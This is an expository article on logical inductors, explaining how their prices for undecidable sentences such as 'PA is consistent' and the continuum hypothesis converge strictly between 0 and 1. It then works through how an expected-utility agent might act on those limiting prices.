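# Acting on undecidable sentences: what a logical inductor's limiting prices tell an agent to do

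## What are logical inductors and undecidable sentences?

A logical inductor is a computer procedure that gives every sentence of a formal mathematical language a number between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and revises these numbers as it receives more theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea to fill a gap in ordinary probability theory. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If the digit is in fact a 7, then the claim that it is a 7 follows from "1+1=2" (it follows from anything), and a sentence must be at least as probable as whatever implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Logical inductors don't have to meet this requirement at any finite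 stage, but they do meet it in the limit.

Uncertainty about a digit of π is temporary, because a proof eventually settles the question and the inductor's probability goes to 1 or 0. But the axioms neither prove nor refute some sentences, and for these the probability settles somewhere between 0 and 1. An agent whose goals depend on such a sentence can act on that probability, but no proof will ever replace it with an answer. How the agent should act, and how much its choices depend on the particular inductor it uses, are questions for decision theory. Whether such a goal is well defined is partly a question for mathematical logic.

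### Theories and what they leave open

A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference. A theory is a set of axioms that a computer program can list, together with everything the axioms prove. The two theories that matter most below are Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms about the natural numbers, addition and multiplication, and ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, which is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. A program can check proofs, so it can eventually print every theorem of PA by working through all candidate proofs in order of length. But it cannot in general tell whether a sentence it hasn't printed yet will ever be printed.

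A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation, and it is consistent when it never both proves and refutes the same sentence. A sentence is undecidable in a consistent theory when the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in the sharper form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, implies that every consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic has undecidable sentences. The word always needs a theory attached to it. Add an undecidable sentence to the axioms, and the enlarged theory proves it in one line. (Computer scientists also use "undecidable" for families of questions that no program can answer across the board, as with the halting problem. That is a different notion.)

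A completion of a theory is a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence of the language that agrees with the theory. Every theorem is true in every completion, but an undecidable sentence φ is true in some completions and false in others. The theory does not refute φ, so the theory plus φ is consistent. We can extend it to a completion in which φ is true by going through all the sentences of the language in some order, accepting each one that is consistent with everything accepted so far and accepting its negation otherwise. The same procedure, starting from the theory plus not-φ, gives a completion in which φ is false. No program can carry out all these consistency checks for PA, so the argument shows that completions exist but does not provide a way to compute one.

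### Three sentences to keep in mind

The first example, for an inductor over PA, is "PA is consistent". Gödel's methods turn it into the sentence of arithmetic that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of PA. His second incompleteness theorem shows that PA does not prove this sentence, provided that PA is consistent. PA does not refute it either, because the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers and a refutation would prove something false about them. ZFC does prove it. PA still has completions in which the sentence is false. These describe structures with extra "non-standard" numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, one of which fills the role of a code for a proof of a contradiction.

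The second is the continuum hypothesis, for an inductor over ZFC. It states that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all reals. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC does not refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC does not prove it (both results assume that ZFC is consistent).

The third is a bare symbol *b* that the language counts as a sentence but no axiom mentions. It is trivially undecidable, because changing its truth value doesn't affect whether any axiom holds. Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence of such symbols to study how inductors handle data from outside mathematics, but one is enough here.

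The three sentences have the same standing within the theory, but they differ in whether there seems to be a fact about whether they are true. Hardly anyone doubts that there is a fact about whether some finite string of symbols is a proof of a contradiction from PA. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about the continuum hypothesis. There is no such fact about *b*, since nobody has given it a meaning.

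### Prices and traders

An inductor over PA receives the theorems of PA in stages from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, …, each containing the one before. In a simple version, Dₙ contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. "Day n" is the nth step of the procedure, however long that step takes to compute. The only requirement is that, in the long run, the released sentences rule out exactly the assignments of truth values that conflict with the theory.

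Each day the inductor assigns every sentence a fraction from 0 to 1 as its price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so someone who thinks φ is 70 per cent likely would expect to break even at a price of 0.7. A computable sequence of such price lists is called a market, and this definition alone doesn't require the prices to be reasonable.

Traders constrain the prices. A trader is a rule that maps the prices so far, including today's, to orders to buy and sell at today's prices. If φ is priced at 40 cents and ψ at 30, buying 3 shares of φ and selling 2 shares of ψ costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only traders that meet two conditions. The time needed to compute a trader's orders for day n must grow at most polynomially in n, and the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices.

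The second limit is needed to construct an inductor, because without it there may be no price at which a trader leaves a sentence alone. A language that can describe computations can also describe the market, so it contains a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader can buy that sentence whenever the price is under 50 cents and sell it otherwise, the trader will trade at every price. If the order has to shrink smoothly to zero before it changes from buying to selling, there is a price at which the trader does not trade.

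Exploitation is the central definition. After n days a trader has some cash, possibly a negative amount, and some shares, and the worth of the shares depends on which sentences are true. An assignment of truth values survives on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Work out the trader's net worth on each day under each surviving assignment, and collect all the results in one set:

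{ value of all trades up to day n under W : n = 1, 2, 3, …; W survives on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound and no upper bound. Roughly, the trader risks a limited sum and can gain an unlimited one.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market over PA that prices "1+1=2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader who buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process releases "1+1=2" on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and the shares might be worth nothing if some surviving assignment still makes the sentence false. From day 10 on, every surviving assignment makes the sentence true. The trader then has ten shares worth $10 that cost $5, and each further day adds 50 cents, so by day 1,000 the gain is $500. The trader exploits the market because its worst case never falls below −$4.50 while its gains grow without limit, so the market is not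 a logical inductor.

It follows from the definition that the same strategy fails if "PA is consistent" replaces "1+1=2". After n days the trader holds n shares that cost n/2 dollars. PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence, so assignments that make it true and assignments that make it false are never ruled out. The trader's net worth is +n/2 under the first kind and −n/2 under the second. Its possible gain grows without limit, but so does its possible loss, so it does not exploit the market. The same holds at a steady price of 0.2 or 0.9 instead of 0.5.

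The prices of undecidable sentences are still constrained, because traders can profit from prices that are inconsistent with each other, even if none of the sentences is ever decided. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences that the theory can't prove individually, though it proves that at least one of them is true. "PA is consistent" and its negation are such a pair. If the first trades at 20 cents and the second at 30, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Any assignment of truth values that respects "not" makes exactly one batch worth $10, so the trader is $5 ahead without needing a view on whether PA is consistent. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the trade the next day.

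A logical inductor is a market that satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a given deductive process, meaning that no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program produces a logical inductor. The program sets each day's prices so that a weighted mixture of traders gains almost nothing.

### Where the prices end up

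What follows relies mainly on two theorems about the long run. The first is that for every sentence φ, decidable or not, the prices P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ), … converge to a single number, the limiting price P∞(φ).

The proof starts by assuming that the price of φ does not converge. Then for some level p and some margin ε, the price falls below p − ε infinitely often and rises above p + ε infinitely often. For example, it might keep swinging between less than 40 cents and more than 60. A trader who buys a share on each dip and sells it on the next peak earns at least 20 cents per swing, so the trader's total profit grows without bound.

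The full proof has to repair this trader in two places. It jumps abruptly between buying and selling, which the continuity rule forbids, so the repaired version starts buying when the price drops below p − ε/2 and reaches full size only at p − ε, with selling phased in the same way on the other side. The crude trader might also buy 10 shares before a peak arrives, then 100 before the next one, then 1,000. It would profit every time and still have no limit on what it could lose, and so it would not exploit anything. The repaired trader never holds more than one share. Every fraction of a share it trades changes hands at a price at least ε/2 better than p, which leads to the inequality

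cash after n days ≥ −p + (ε/2) × (total number of shares bought and sold so far).

If the swings continue forever, the total keeps growing and so does the cash, while the possible loss never exceeds p. A logical inductor cannot be exploited this way, so its prices must settle. The argument does not depend on whether φ is true, so the theorem covers "PA is consistent", the continuum hypothesis and *b* as well as provable sentences. A separate proof shows that the limiting prices of these three lie strictly between 0 and 1.

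The second theorem, limit coherence, concerns how the limiting prices fit together. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, an abridged account of the same work, state it in terms of completions. There is a probability distribution over all the completions of the theory such that P∞(φ) is the probability of drawing a completion in which φ is true. By a result of Haim Gaifman's from 1964 it is enough to check three conditions: theorems have limiting price 1, refuted sentences have limiting price 0, and when the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true,

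P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

For each condition, some trader would profit if the condition failed. For example, if the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the deductive process to establish the theorem and then make about 10 cents a day by buying it.

The condition on exclusive sentences is the one that bears on undecidable sentences, as an example from set theory shows. Given the axioms of ZFC, the continuum hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the set of real numbers has the smallest infinite size above that of the natural numbers. A rival claim is that it has the next size up. ZFC can't prove or refute either claim, but it proves that they are not both true. Suppose their prices settle at 0.3 and 0.4, while the price of their disjunction settles at 0.6. A trader can buy a share of the disjunction for 60 cents and sell a share of each claim for a total of 70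 cents. If neither claim is true, all three shares are worthless. If one is true, the trader receives $1 on the disjunction and owes $1 on that claim. Either way the trader keeps 10 cents, and can repeat the trade daily. If the disjunction's price were 0.8, the reverse trade would earn the same amount, so only a price of 0.7 is stable.

Two familiar rules of probability follow. The limiting prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, because the two exclude each other and their disjunction is a theorem. If the theory proves that φ implies ψ, then P∞(φ) is at most P∞(ψ), because φ excludes not-ψ, so P∞(φ) + P∞(not-ψ) is at most 1, and P∞(not-ψ) equals 1 − P∞(ψ) by the first rule.

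These rules relate prices to one another but don't determine their values. Limiting prices of 0.3 and 0.4 for the two claims about the reals are coherent if the disjunction has a price of 0.7, and so are 0.05 and 0.9 if it has a price of 0.95. Prices of 0.6 and 0.7 are incoherent because the disjunction would need a price of 1.3, and no price can exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a 2012 algorithm by Abram Demski is also coherent in the limit. They claim that their own prices have the advantage of becoming reasonable well before proofs arrive, but an undecidable sentence can be neither proved nor disproved.

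### What the criterion does not promise

Both theorems are about the limit, and neither guarantees a good price by any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, including the price of "1+1=2", and the result would still satisfy the criterion, though the prices would badly mislead an agent that had to act that day. This is roughly because traders can gain only a finite sum from one bad day, while exploiting the market requires unlimited gains.

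Waiting longer helps, but no program can compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. That program could be used to test whether any sentence is provable. The test would search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price outside the margin after the named day. One of these searches must succeed, because an unprovable sentence has a limiting price below 1. But no program can test for provability in a consistent theory that can describe computations, so no program can name the days.

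The criterion also does not tell an agent how to make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm is not a decision-making one, meaning that it does not choose which questions to spend its computing time on. It does not choose between actions either, since the definition contains prices, trades and truth assignments but no options or utilities. If the price of the continuum hypothesis settles at 0.3, an agent needs a separate rule for acting on that price.

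## Why do the prices of undecidable sentences stop short of 0 and 1?

A sentence's limiting price is above 0 if the theory does not refute it and below 1 if the theory does not prove it. The theory neither proves nor refutes an undecidable sentence, so the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result non-dogmatism.

The proof that an undecidable sentence's limiting price stays above 0 relies on a trader that profits when the price of an unrefuted sentence falls too low. Limit coherence alone is not enough, because a probability distribution that puts all its weight on completions in which the continuum hypothesis is false is coherent and gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.

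### A trader with one dollar

Suppose that the theory does not refute φ, but the price of φ sinks to 0 anyway. The trader in the proof has one dollar. It buys one share for at most 50 cents when the price drops below 1/2, a second for at most 25 cents when the price drops below 1/4, a third for at most 12.5 cents below 1/8, and so on. It never sells. However many shares it buys, the total cost stays below

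1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

A price that falls to 0 eventually passes every one of these thresholds, so the number of shares grows without limit. However many shares the trader holds, it loses less than $1 if φ is false. If φ is true, it gains more than $9 with ten shares and more than $999 with a thousand. The theory is consistent with φ, so on every day some surviving assignment makes φ true, and the gain under that assignment counts as a possible value of the trader's net worth. These possible values are therefore bounded below but not above, which means that the trader exploits the market. No polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price cannot fall to 0.

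If the price instead falls to 0.1 and stays there, the trader buys three shares and stops, because 0.1 is below 1/8 but above 1/16. It can lose at most the 87.5 cents it paid, and it gains less than $3 if φ is true, so it does not exploit the market. At a price of 0.01 it would stop after six shares, and at 0.001 after nine. The trader therefore rules out a limit of exactly 0 but doesn't push the price up to any particular level.

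The version in the full proof also obeys the continuity rule. It buys none of the kth share at a price of 1/2ᵏ, and its order grows steadily as the price falls, reaching a whole share at half that price. At a steady price of 0.1, it buys the first two shares outright, then 40 per cent of the third, then 40 per cent of what is left of the third, and so on, so its holding approaches three shares. On day n it considers fewer than n thresholds, so it buys only finitely many shares that day even if the price is 0.

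A mirror image of this trader keeps the price from rising to 1. It sells one share above 1/2, a second above 3/4, a third above 7/8, and so on. If φ is true, the trader must pay $1 on each share, so it loses at most 50 cents on the first, 25 cents on the second and 12.5 cents on the third. Its total possible loss is again below $1, while its possible gain grows with every sale.

Like convergence and coherence, non-dogmatism concerns only the limit. It is mainly useful for conditioning. The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B, which is undefined when B has probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their abridged account that non-dogmatic beliefs avoid this problem for any sentence the theory leaves open. Someone who decides to add the continuum hypothesis to ZFC can condition an existing inductor on it, and the resulting prices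 form a logical inductor over the enlarged theory.

### How close to 0 or 1 can the price get?

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a quantitative version, the Occam bounds. For every logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that, for every sentence φ,

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not prove φ.

Here κ(φ) is the prefix complexity of φ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ on some fixed general-purpose computer where no valid program is the beginning of another. Because of this restriction, the sum of 2^(−κ(φ)) over all sentences is at most 1.

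The proof uses this sum as a budget. Trader k sets aside 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ, at most one dollar in total. It waits until the price of φ is below that allowance divided by k + 1, and then buys k + 1 shares. (No program can compute κ, but the trader can approach each allowance from below by running more programs for longer.) If no constant C worked, then for every k some unrefuted sentence would be cheap enough for trader k to buy. Trader k would then stand to gain at least k dollars while risking at most one.

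The last step is to combine this family into a single trader that exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues have a general lemma for this, but the derivation is short. The combined trader runs trader 4 at half scale, trader 16 at quarter scale, trader 64 at one-eighth scale, and so on. Its total risk is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, while the possible gains from the individual traders are at least $2, $4, $8, and so on. Trader k makes no trades before day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. The combined trader would therefore exploit the market, which no trader can do to a logical inductor, so some C must work.

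The resulting bounds are so close to 0 and 1 that, for practical purposes, they allow any price. If the shortest program for a sentence has 100 bits, the floor is C times about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the ceiling is the same distance below 1.

A large C would not help much, because the same C has to work for every sentence. Let κ₀ be the complexity of the simplest undecidable sentence. That sentence's floor cannot be above its ceiling, so C × 2^(−κ₀) is at most 1/2. For an undecidable sentence whose complexity is 100 bits higher, the guaranteed floor is at most 2^(−101), or about 4 × 10⁻³¹. This limits only what the theorem guarantees, and the actual price may be much higher.

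C also depends on the inductor. The theorem proves by contradiction that each inductor has such a constant, which gives no way to calculate it. No single constant works for every inductor, because someone can build an inductor whose limiting price for a given undecidable sentence is as small as they like. C depends on the choice of computer too. Switching to another general-purpose computer changes every κ(φ) by at most a fixed number of bits, so the bound still holds with a different C. But if that number is 20, the lower bound on a particular sentence's price can change by a factor of about a million.

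A separate theorem covers the addition of infinitely many axioms. If an inductor priced each new axiom at 1/2 and treated them as independent, its price for the conjunction of the first n would be 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in the limit. If a program can generate a list of sentences, and the whole list is consistent with the theory, then the limiting prices of those sentences all lie above a single positive number. The sentences can be longer and longer conjunctions, so an inductor over PA gives positive probability to the whole infinite series that starts with "PA is consistent", goes on to "PA together with that sentence is consistent", and continues in the same way. Again, the theorem does not establish how large the probability is.

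### Why traders cannot correct the price

A trader who considers the price of φ too low and buys one share every day has the same problem as the earlier trader who kept buying "PA is consistent" at 50 cents. At a steady price of 20 cents, the trader gains 80 cents a day if φ is true and loses 20 cents a day if φ is false. Its possible loss has no limit, so it does not exploit the market even if φ is true.

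A more cautious trader doesn't succeed either. This is another short derivation. If the price stays at p, buying a share and selling it later cancel out, so only the number h of shares now held matters. The trader's net worth is h × (1 − p) if φ is true and −h × p if φ is false. If the trader never risks more than B dollars, it can hold at most B/p shares, so it can gain at most

B × (1 − p)/p.

At a price of 0.2, a trader who spends one dollar buys five shares and can gain at most $4. A trader who sells instead can gain at most 25 cents for each dollar at risk. Both limits are finite at every price p strictly between 0 and 1. The dollar trader in the previous proof can make unbounded gains only because the price falls to 0, which makes the buyer's limit of (1 − p)/p per dollar grow without bound.

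These limits cover trades in φ alone. Trades that combine φ with related sentences can force the prices to be coherent, but many different prices for φ are coherent.

When a theory does decide the sentences, a trader can bet the same money again and again. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing the digits soon becomes hopeless. The nth sentence in their list is "the nth of these digits is a 7". If the sequence is what they call pseudorandom, meaning that there is no efficient way to predict the digits, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 per cent.

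Suppose the price stayed at 5 cents instead. A trader could buy a share and wait, perhaps for a very long time, until the deductive process settled the sentence. About one share in ten would pay $1, so the average gain would be 5 cents per share. The trader in the proof limits its risk by holding at most one share in total of unsettled sentences, and it buys again as its old purchases are settled, so its gains grow without limit. If it bought a share of an undecidable sentence, that share would never be settled, and the trader could never free the money for another purchase.

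The theorems on calibration and unbiasedness also assume that the theory decides every sentence in the list, and a sentence counts as true if the theory proves it. The calibration theorem applies to the days on which the price of that day's sentence is close to, say, 0.8. If the proportion of theorems among those sentences converges, it converges to about 0.8. According to the unbiasedness theorem, the average gap between prices and outcomes cannot converge to anything except 0 on any infinite selection of days that a trader could pick out efficiently.

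Without that assumption, the unbiasedness theorem would be false. A list that alternates between an undecidable sentence φ and its negation is a counterexample. The theory proves neither sentence, so the proportion of theorems in the list is 0. But by limit coherence, the limiting prices of φ and not-φ add up to 1, so the average price tends to 1/2 rather than 0.

The theorem still fails if we count true sentences as true even when the theory does not prove them. Suppose a list repeats "PA is consistent" every day. Every entry is true, but an inductor over PA settles on a price p below 1, so the average price also converges to p, which is too low by 1 − p. Anyone who accepts that PA is consistent can see this bias, but no trader can exploit it.

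Garrabrant and colleagues extend these theorems to combinations of sentences that have the same value in every completion. One share of φ plus one share of not-φ is such a combination, because it is always worth $1. The extended theorems can therefore constrain the sum of the two prices, but they don't determine either price.

### The case of "PA is consistent"

An inductor over PA comes very close to certainty about weaker sentences of the form "no proof of a contradiction from PA has m or fewer symbols", where m is a specific number. A program can check the finitely many candidate proofs within that limit, and PA can verify the result of any finished computation, so PA proves each of these sentences. The proof may be far too long for the deductive process to release soon.

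A logical inductor can assign high prices to these claims before they are proved. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of the claim that the theory has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. A program can write these claims down quickly even when proving them takes very long. If their prices fell below 0.99 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect $1, and repeat this for unlimited profit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

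Given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, the day-n price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction in each theory is very long. So the inductor does more than assume consistency until someone finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA also becomes confident that ZFC has no contradiction up to any given length, just as it does for PA.

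"PA is consistent" means that no PA proof of any length ends in a contradiction. PA does not prove this sentence, so by non-dogmatism its limiting price is below 1. This at first seems to conflict with the results for finite lengths. The claim for each particular length is a theorem and has limiting price 1, and there are only countably many such claims, so by the ordinary rules of probability they are all true together with probability 1.

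The general sentence, however, is a different claim from all the finite ones together. Some completions have non-standard numbers and make "PA is consistent" false. The finite claim still holds in them for every ordinary number m, because the supposed proof of a contradiction is longer than any proof the finite claims cover. Checking more proofs therefore never rules out these completions or settles a bet on the general sentence.

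The same contrast appears with a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one. The program never halts, but PA cannot prove this. For any computable f, the inductor's price on day n for "it halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n grows, but its price for "it halts at some point" converges to a value above 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their results do not guarantee that the limiting price of "PA is consistent" is particularly high. It could be 0.99 or 0.01, even if the inductor is nearly certain, for every finite length, that PA has no proof of a contradiction of that length. Coherence does require the price to be at least as high as the limiting price of "ZFC is consistent", because PA proves that if ZFC is consistent then so is PA.

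An inductor over ZFC gives "PA is consistent" a limiting price of 1, because ZFC proves it. But if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so the inductor's limiting price for "ZFC is consistent" is below 1.

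## What does an agent do when its utility depends on an undecidable sentence?

An agent that maximises expected utility weights each possible outcome by its probability, and an inductor's price can serve as that probability. Suppose an action has utility u if φ is true and v if φ is false. Its value on day n is

Pₙ(φ) × u + (1 − Pₙ(φ)) × v,

and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. The formula uses 1 − Pₙ(φ) instead of the price of not-φ because the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1 on any given day. They do in the limit, so it makes no lasting difference which of the two the agent uses.

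Most of what follows uses one decision. The agent can act or abstain. Acting has a utility of +10 if φ is true and −5 if φ is false, and abstaining has a utility of 0 either way. At a price of p, acting is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5.

The expected utility of acting is zero when p is 1/3, the break-even price. At a price of 0.5 it is 2.5, so the agent acts. At 0.2 it is −2, so the agent abstains. More generally, an action that gains g if φ is true and loses l if φ is false has a break-even price of l/(g + l). If the possible loss were 40 instead of 5, the agent would act only at prices above 0.8.

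Acting is like buying 15 shares of φ for $5, or a third of a dollar each. The buyer gains $10 if φ is true and loses $5 if it is false, so the purchase is attractive when the market price of a share is above a third of a dollar. But a share of an undecidable sentence never pays out, and the agent never finds out whether its action had a utility of +10 or −5. These utilities measure how much the agent cares about whether φ is true, not payments it will receive.

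### Expected values of uncertain quantities

Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values for a logical inductor, and the rule above is a special case of their definition. They start with logically uncertain variables, which are formulas that the theory proves are true of exactly one number, though it may not prove which one. The simplest example is the indicator of φ, which equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. If φ is undecidable, the theory still proves that the indicator has exactly one value, but that value is 1 in some completions of the theory and 0 in others.

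For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is an average of n prices:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)].

Suppose that on day 10 the inductor's prices correspond to certainty that X is 0.7. The seven claims from "X > 0" to "X > 0.6" have a price of 1 and the other three have a price of 0, so the average is 0.7. A more familiar formula would divide the range into intervals, multiply each interval's price by its position, and add the results. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid it because the inductor's prices might not yet reflect that X has only one value. Several intervals could then have high prices at once, and the total could exceed 1, which an average of prices cannot do.

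When X is the indicator of φ, each of the n claims is equivalent to φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between the indicator's expectation and the price of φ shrinks to zero as n grows. The acting agent's utility fits this framework once we add 5 to every utility and divide by 15. The utility of acting is then the indicator of φ and the utility of abstaining is 1/3, so the agent compares the indicator's expectation with 1/3. For utilities that depend on several sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the expectation of a weighted sum approaches the weighted sum of the expectations.

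In the limit, the expectation of X is its average value over all completions of the theory, weighted by the probability distribution that the limiting prices define. An agent that follows the rule for long enough therefore maximises its average utility over these completions, including those that describe non-standard numbers.

An undecidable sentence can matter a great deal to an agent or not at all, depending on how the agent's utility is written. Suppose that an agent loses 1 if PA is inconsistent. By non-dogmatism, an inductor over PA gives inconsistency a positive limiting price, so the expected loss stays above zero. Suppose that a second agent loses 1/k, where k is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction, and loses nothing if there is no such proof. For every ordinary number m, PA proves that there is no contradiction of length m or less, so it refutes the claim that the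 loss is 1/m or more. In every completion, the loss is therefore 0 or smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, and its limiting expectation is exactly 0. (This is derived from the definition of a variable's value in a completion.) In the long run, only the first agent needs to consider the price of "PA is consistent".

### When the choice settles

Suppose the agent reconsiders its decision every day at the new price. If the limiting price is not exactly 1/3, the agent changes its choice only finitely often. For example, if the limit is 0.4, the price eventually stays within 0.06 of it. From then on the price is at least 0.34, so the agent always acts. The same argument works for any limit other than 1/3, with a smaller margin if the limit is closer to 1/3. Another inductor over the same theory may have a limit on the other side of 1/3, and an agent with the same goal that uses its prices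 would then settle on the opposite choice.

No program can compute, for every sentence, the day on which the agent's choice settles. The earlier result on convergence showed that no program can compute when a theorem's price gets close to 1. The agent only needs to know which side of 1/3 the price ends up on, but a short derivation shows that no program can compute this for every sentence either.

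No program can name, for every sentence, a day after which the agent's choice never changes if it settles at all. Suppose one could, and call the choice on the day after the named day the program's verdict. The verdict on every theorem must be "act", because the price of a theorem tends to 1, and the verdict on every refuted sentence must be "abstain". Gödel's methods give a sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to "the verdict on G is 'abstain'". If the verdict on G is "abstain", the theory can verify the computation and so proves G, but then the verdict must be "act", a contradiction. If the verdict is "act", the theory can verify that too and so refutes G, but then the verdict must be "abstain", which is also a contradiction.

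Knowing the limit would not help, because a logical inductor can have arbitrarily bad prices on any finite number of days. An agent that somehow knew the limit was 0.4 still couldn't deduce when the price would last fall below 1/3.

The cost of choosing too early does have a bound, though. If the choice on day n differs from the final one, then 1/3 lies between that day's price and the limit. Judged by the limiting price, the mistake costs 15 times the distance from the limit to 1/3, which is at most

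15 × |Pₙ(φ) − P∞(φ)|.

The agent may keep switching between actions for much longer when the limiting price is 0.34 than when it is 0.9. But it loses only 0.1 in expected utility per mistake, calculated from the limiting price, compared with 8.5 when the limit is 0.9.

If the limit is exactly 1/3, the choice may never settle. The price can keep crossing 1/3 by smaller and smaller amounts as it converges, and each crossing changes which action is better. An agent that stuck with one action would lose little, judged by each day's price. The difference between the two actions is 0.1 at a price of 0.34 and 0.01 at 0.334, and it shrinks to zero as the price approaches 1/3. If the agent faces the decision every day, its average loss per day also shrinks to zero, although the total may still be infinite.

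Endless switching matters more if each switch reduces utility by a fixed amount. The agent can prevent it by starting to act only when the price rises above 1/3 + ε and stopping only when it falls below 1/3 − ε. Each further switch then requires the price to move by more than 2ε, which a convergent price can do only finitely many times. The agent therefore eventually settles on one choice, even if the limit is 1/3. With ε = 0.01, it gives up at most 0.15 in expected utility on any day, calculated at that day's price.

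### Should the agent wait for a proof?

If φ might have a proof or a refutation, an agent may benefit from waiting. At a price of 0.4, acting now has an expected utility of 1. An agent that could first learn whether φ is true would act only if it was, for an expected utility of 10 × 0.4 = 4. It should be willing to wait for a guaranteed answer unless the delay would reduce its utility by more than 3.

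If φ is undecidable, no proof will ever settle it, and the agent can't in general tell that this is the case. No program can list exactly the undecidable sentences of a consistent theory that can describe computations. If one could, we could run it alongside programs that list the theorems and the refutable sentences. Every sentence would eventually appear on one of the three lists, so we would have a test for provability, and no such test exists.

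An agent can sometimes learn from a stronger theory that a sentence is undecidable. For example, ZFC proves that "PA is consistent" is undecidable in PA, so an agent that accepts ZFC as well as its inductor over PA knows not to wait for PA to settle it. PA itself can't prove any sentence undecidable in PA. PA proves that an inconsistent theory proves everything, so if it proved that some sentence had no proof in PA, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. PA therefore never refutes "φ has a proof in PA" for any φ. By non-dogmatism, this claim keeps a positive limiting price in an inductor over PA even when φ is undecidable.

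A search for a proof or refutation of an undecidable φ never halts, so by the earlier result on such programs, the day-n price of "the search succeeds within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable function f. The inductor's prices therefore leave open the possibility that a proof exists, but eventually assign almost no probability to finding one by any deadline the agent could compute in advance.

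An agent that waits until the question is settled therefore never acts on an undecidable sentence. If waiting has the same utility as abstaining, the agent loses nothing by waiting when the limiting price is below 1/3, but at a limiting price of 0.9 it forgoes an action with an expected utility of 8.5.

### The value of a fixed delay

The agent could instead wait until a set day and then act on that day's price, whether or not a proof has arrived. Let p be today's price and q the price on the later day. Deciding today is worth the larger of 15p − 5 and 0, and deciding later is worth the larger of 15q − 5 and 0. Neither expression can change by more than 15 times the change in price, so

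gain from waiting ≤ 15 × |q − p|.

The expected gain from waiting is therefore at most 15 times the expected size of the price movement. It is often much less, because waiting helps only if the price might cross the break-even price. Suppose today's price is 0.4 and the later price is equally likely to be 0.38 or 0.42. The agent will act at either price, so it gains nothing from waiting. If the later price is instead equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the agent will abstain at 0.3 and act at 0.5. Waiting is then worth half of 2.5, or 1.25, compared with 1 for acting now.

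This calculation values the later decision at the later price, although the agent's utility depends on whether φ is true. A theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues justifies the substitution. Suppose a quantity, such as how strongly the agent will act, depends continuously on the later prices. For large n, the day-n expectation of that quantity times the indicator of φ nearly equals the day-n expectation of the quantity times the later price of φ. The continuity condition means the agent can't switch abruptly from abstaining to acting at 1/3, but it can phase the action in between 1/3 and 1/3 + 0.01, for example by acting with a probability that rises continuously from 0 to 1 over that range. This lowers the calculated value by less than 0.04.

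The theorem does not require φ to be decidable, so the inductor's current prices defer to its later prices even for a sentence that no later evidence will settle. We can check that later prices for a digit of π tend to be more accurate. An inductor over ZFC also treats its later prices for the continuum hypothesis as improvements, but no proof in ZFC will show that they were closer to the truth.

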